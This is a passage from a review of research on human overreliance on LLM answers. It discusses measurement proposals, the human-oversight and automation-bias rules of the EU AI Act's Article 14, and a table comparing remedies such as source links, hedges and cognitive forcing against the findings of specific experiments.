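Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance should become central to LLM research and deployment. They propose three changes to how it is measured. The first is to record how much of a long answer people adopt, since they may accept one claim and reject another. The second is to check whether people achieved what they wanted, because advice about a career or a relationship may have no single right answer. The third is to track signals such as clicks on sources, follow-up questions and confidence,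 and in some cases users' learning and well-being.

The proposal does not specify a test that a model must pass before release, or how much overreliance would be too much. Both of Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest starting by showing users a known mixture of right and wrong answers and counting how many of each they accept. Such a test would miss slower effects, including loss of skills.

Ibrahim and colleagues also consider the objection that overreliance will matter less as models improve, and reply that the remaining errors will be harder to spot. This is plausible, but fewer errors can mean less total harm even if people catch a smaller share of them. A developer would need to measure both the number of errors and the share people catch to know which effect is larger.

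### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used to hire staff or judge whether someone can repay a loan. The people overseeing such a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system.

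Under the Act, these rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Making people aware of automation bias is a modest goal, since warnings and training achieved little in the flight simulations. The power to override a system helps only if the overseer can tell when to use it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, all participants could reject the AI's suggestions, but those who saw them immediately still followed 64% of the wrong ones.

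For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 also requires in most cases that two people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Pairs in Skitka's experiments did not do measurably better than individuals, but they worked side by side and may have relied on each other. Separate checks should reduce that problem, but both people will still have seen the same suggested match, so they may make the same mistake.

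### The remedies compared

| Remedy | How it is meant to work | Best evidence | Known cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | People look for flaws in the reasoning | Bansal and colleagues: no measurable gain over showing confidence | Can make wrong answers more persuasive |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Checking takes less effort | Vasconcelos et al.: less overreliance in large mazes | Errors have to be visible in the explanation |
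| Links to sources | People can compare the answer with evidence | Kim and colleagues: agreement with wrong answers fell from 78% to 68% and rose for right ones | Most people never opened a link, and links can raise confidence in errors |
| First-person hedges | Doubt prompts people to check | Kim and colleagues: accuracy rose from 64% to 73% with an AI that was right half the time | People were less keen to use the system |
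| Confidence indicators | People check the doubtful answers | Warren and colleagues: small effects on ratings of accuracy | Mislead people if they don't track errors |
| Cognitive forcing | People think before accepting advice | Buçinca and colleagues: people followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64% | More complex to use, and may lose some right answers |
| General notices | People become more careful overall | Skitka: reminders to verify made no clear difference | Same message for right and wrong answers |
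| Training | People learn what errors to expect | Skitka: people followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions instead of 3.8 | Did not help with errors the system failed to announce |
| Clarifying questions | The answer fits the user's needs better | Zheng and colleagues: people accepted more correct responses, 76% instead of 61% | They also accepted more faulty ones, 52% instead of 39% |
| Independent checks | A different method exposes the error | Kamoi and colleagues: models corrected themselves well with reliable outside feedback | Little protection against shared errors |
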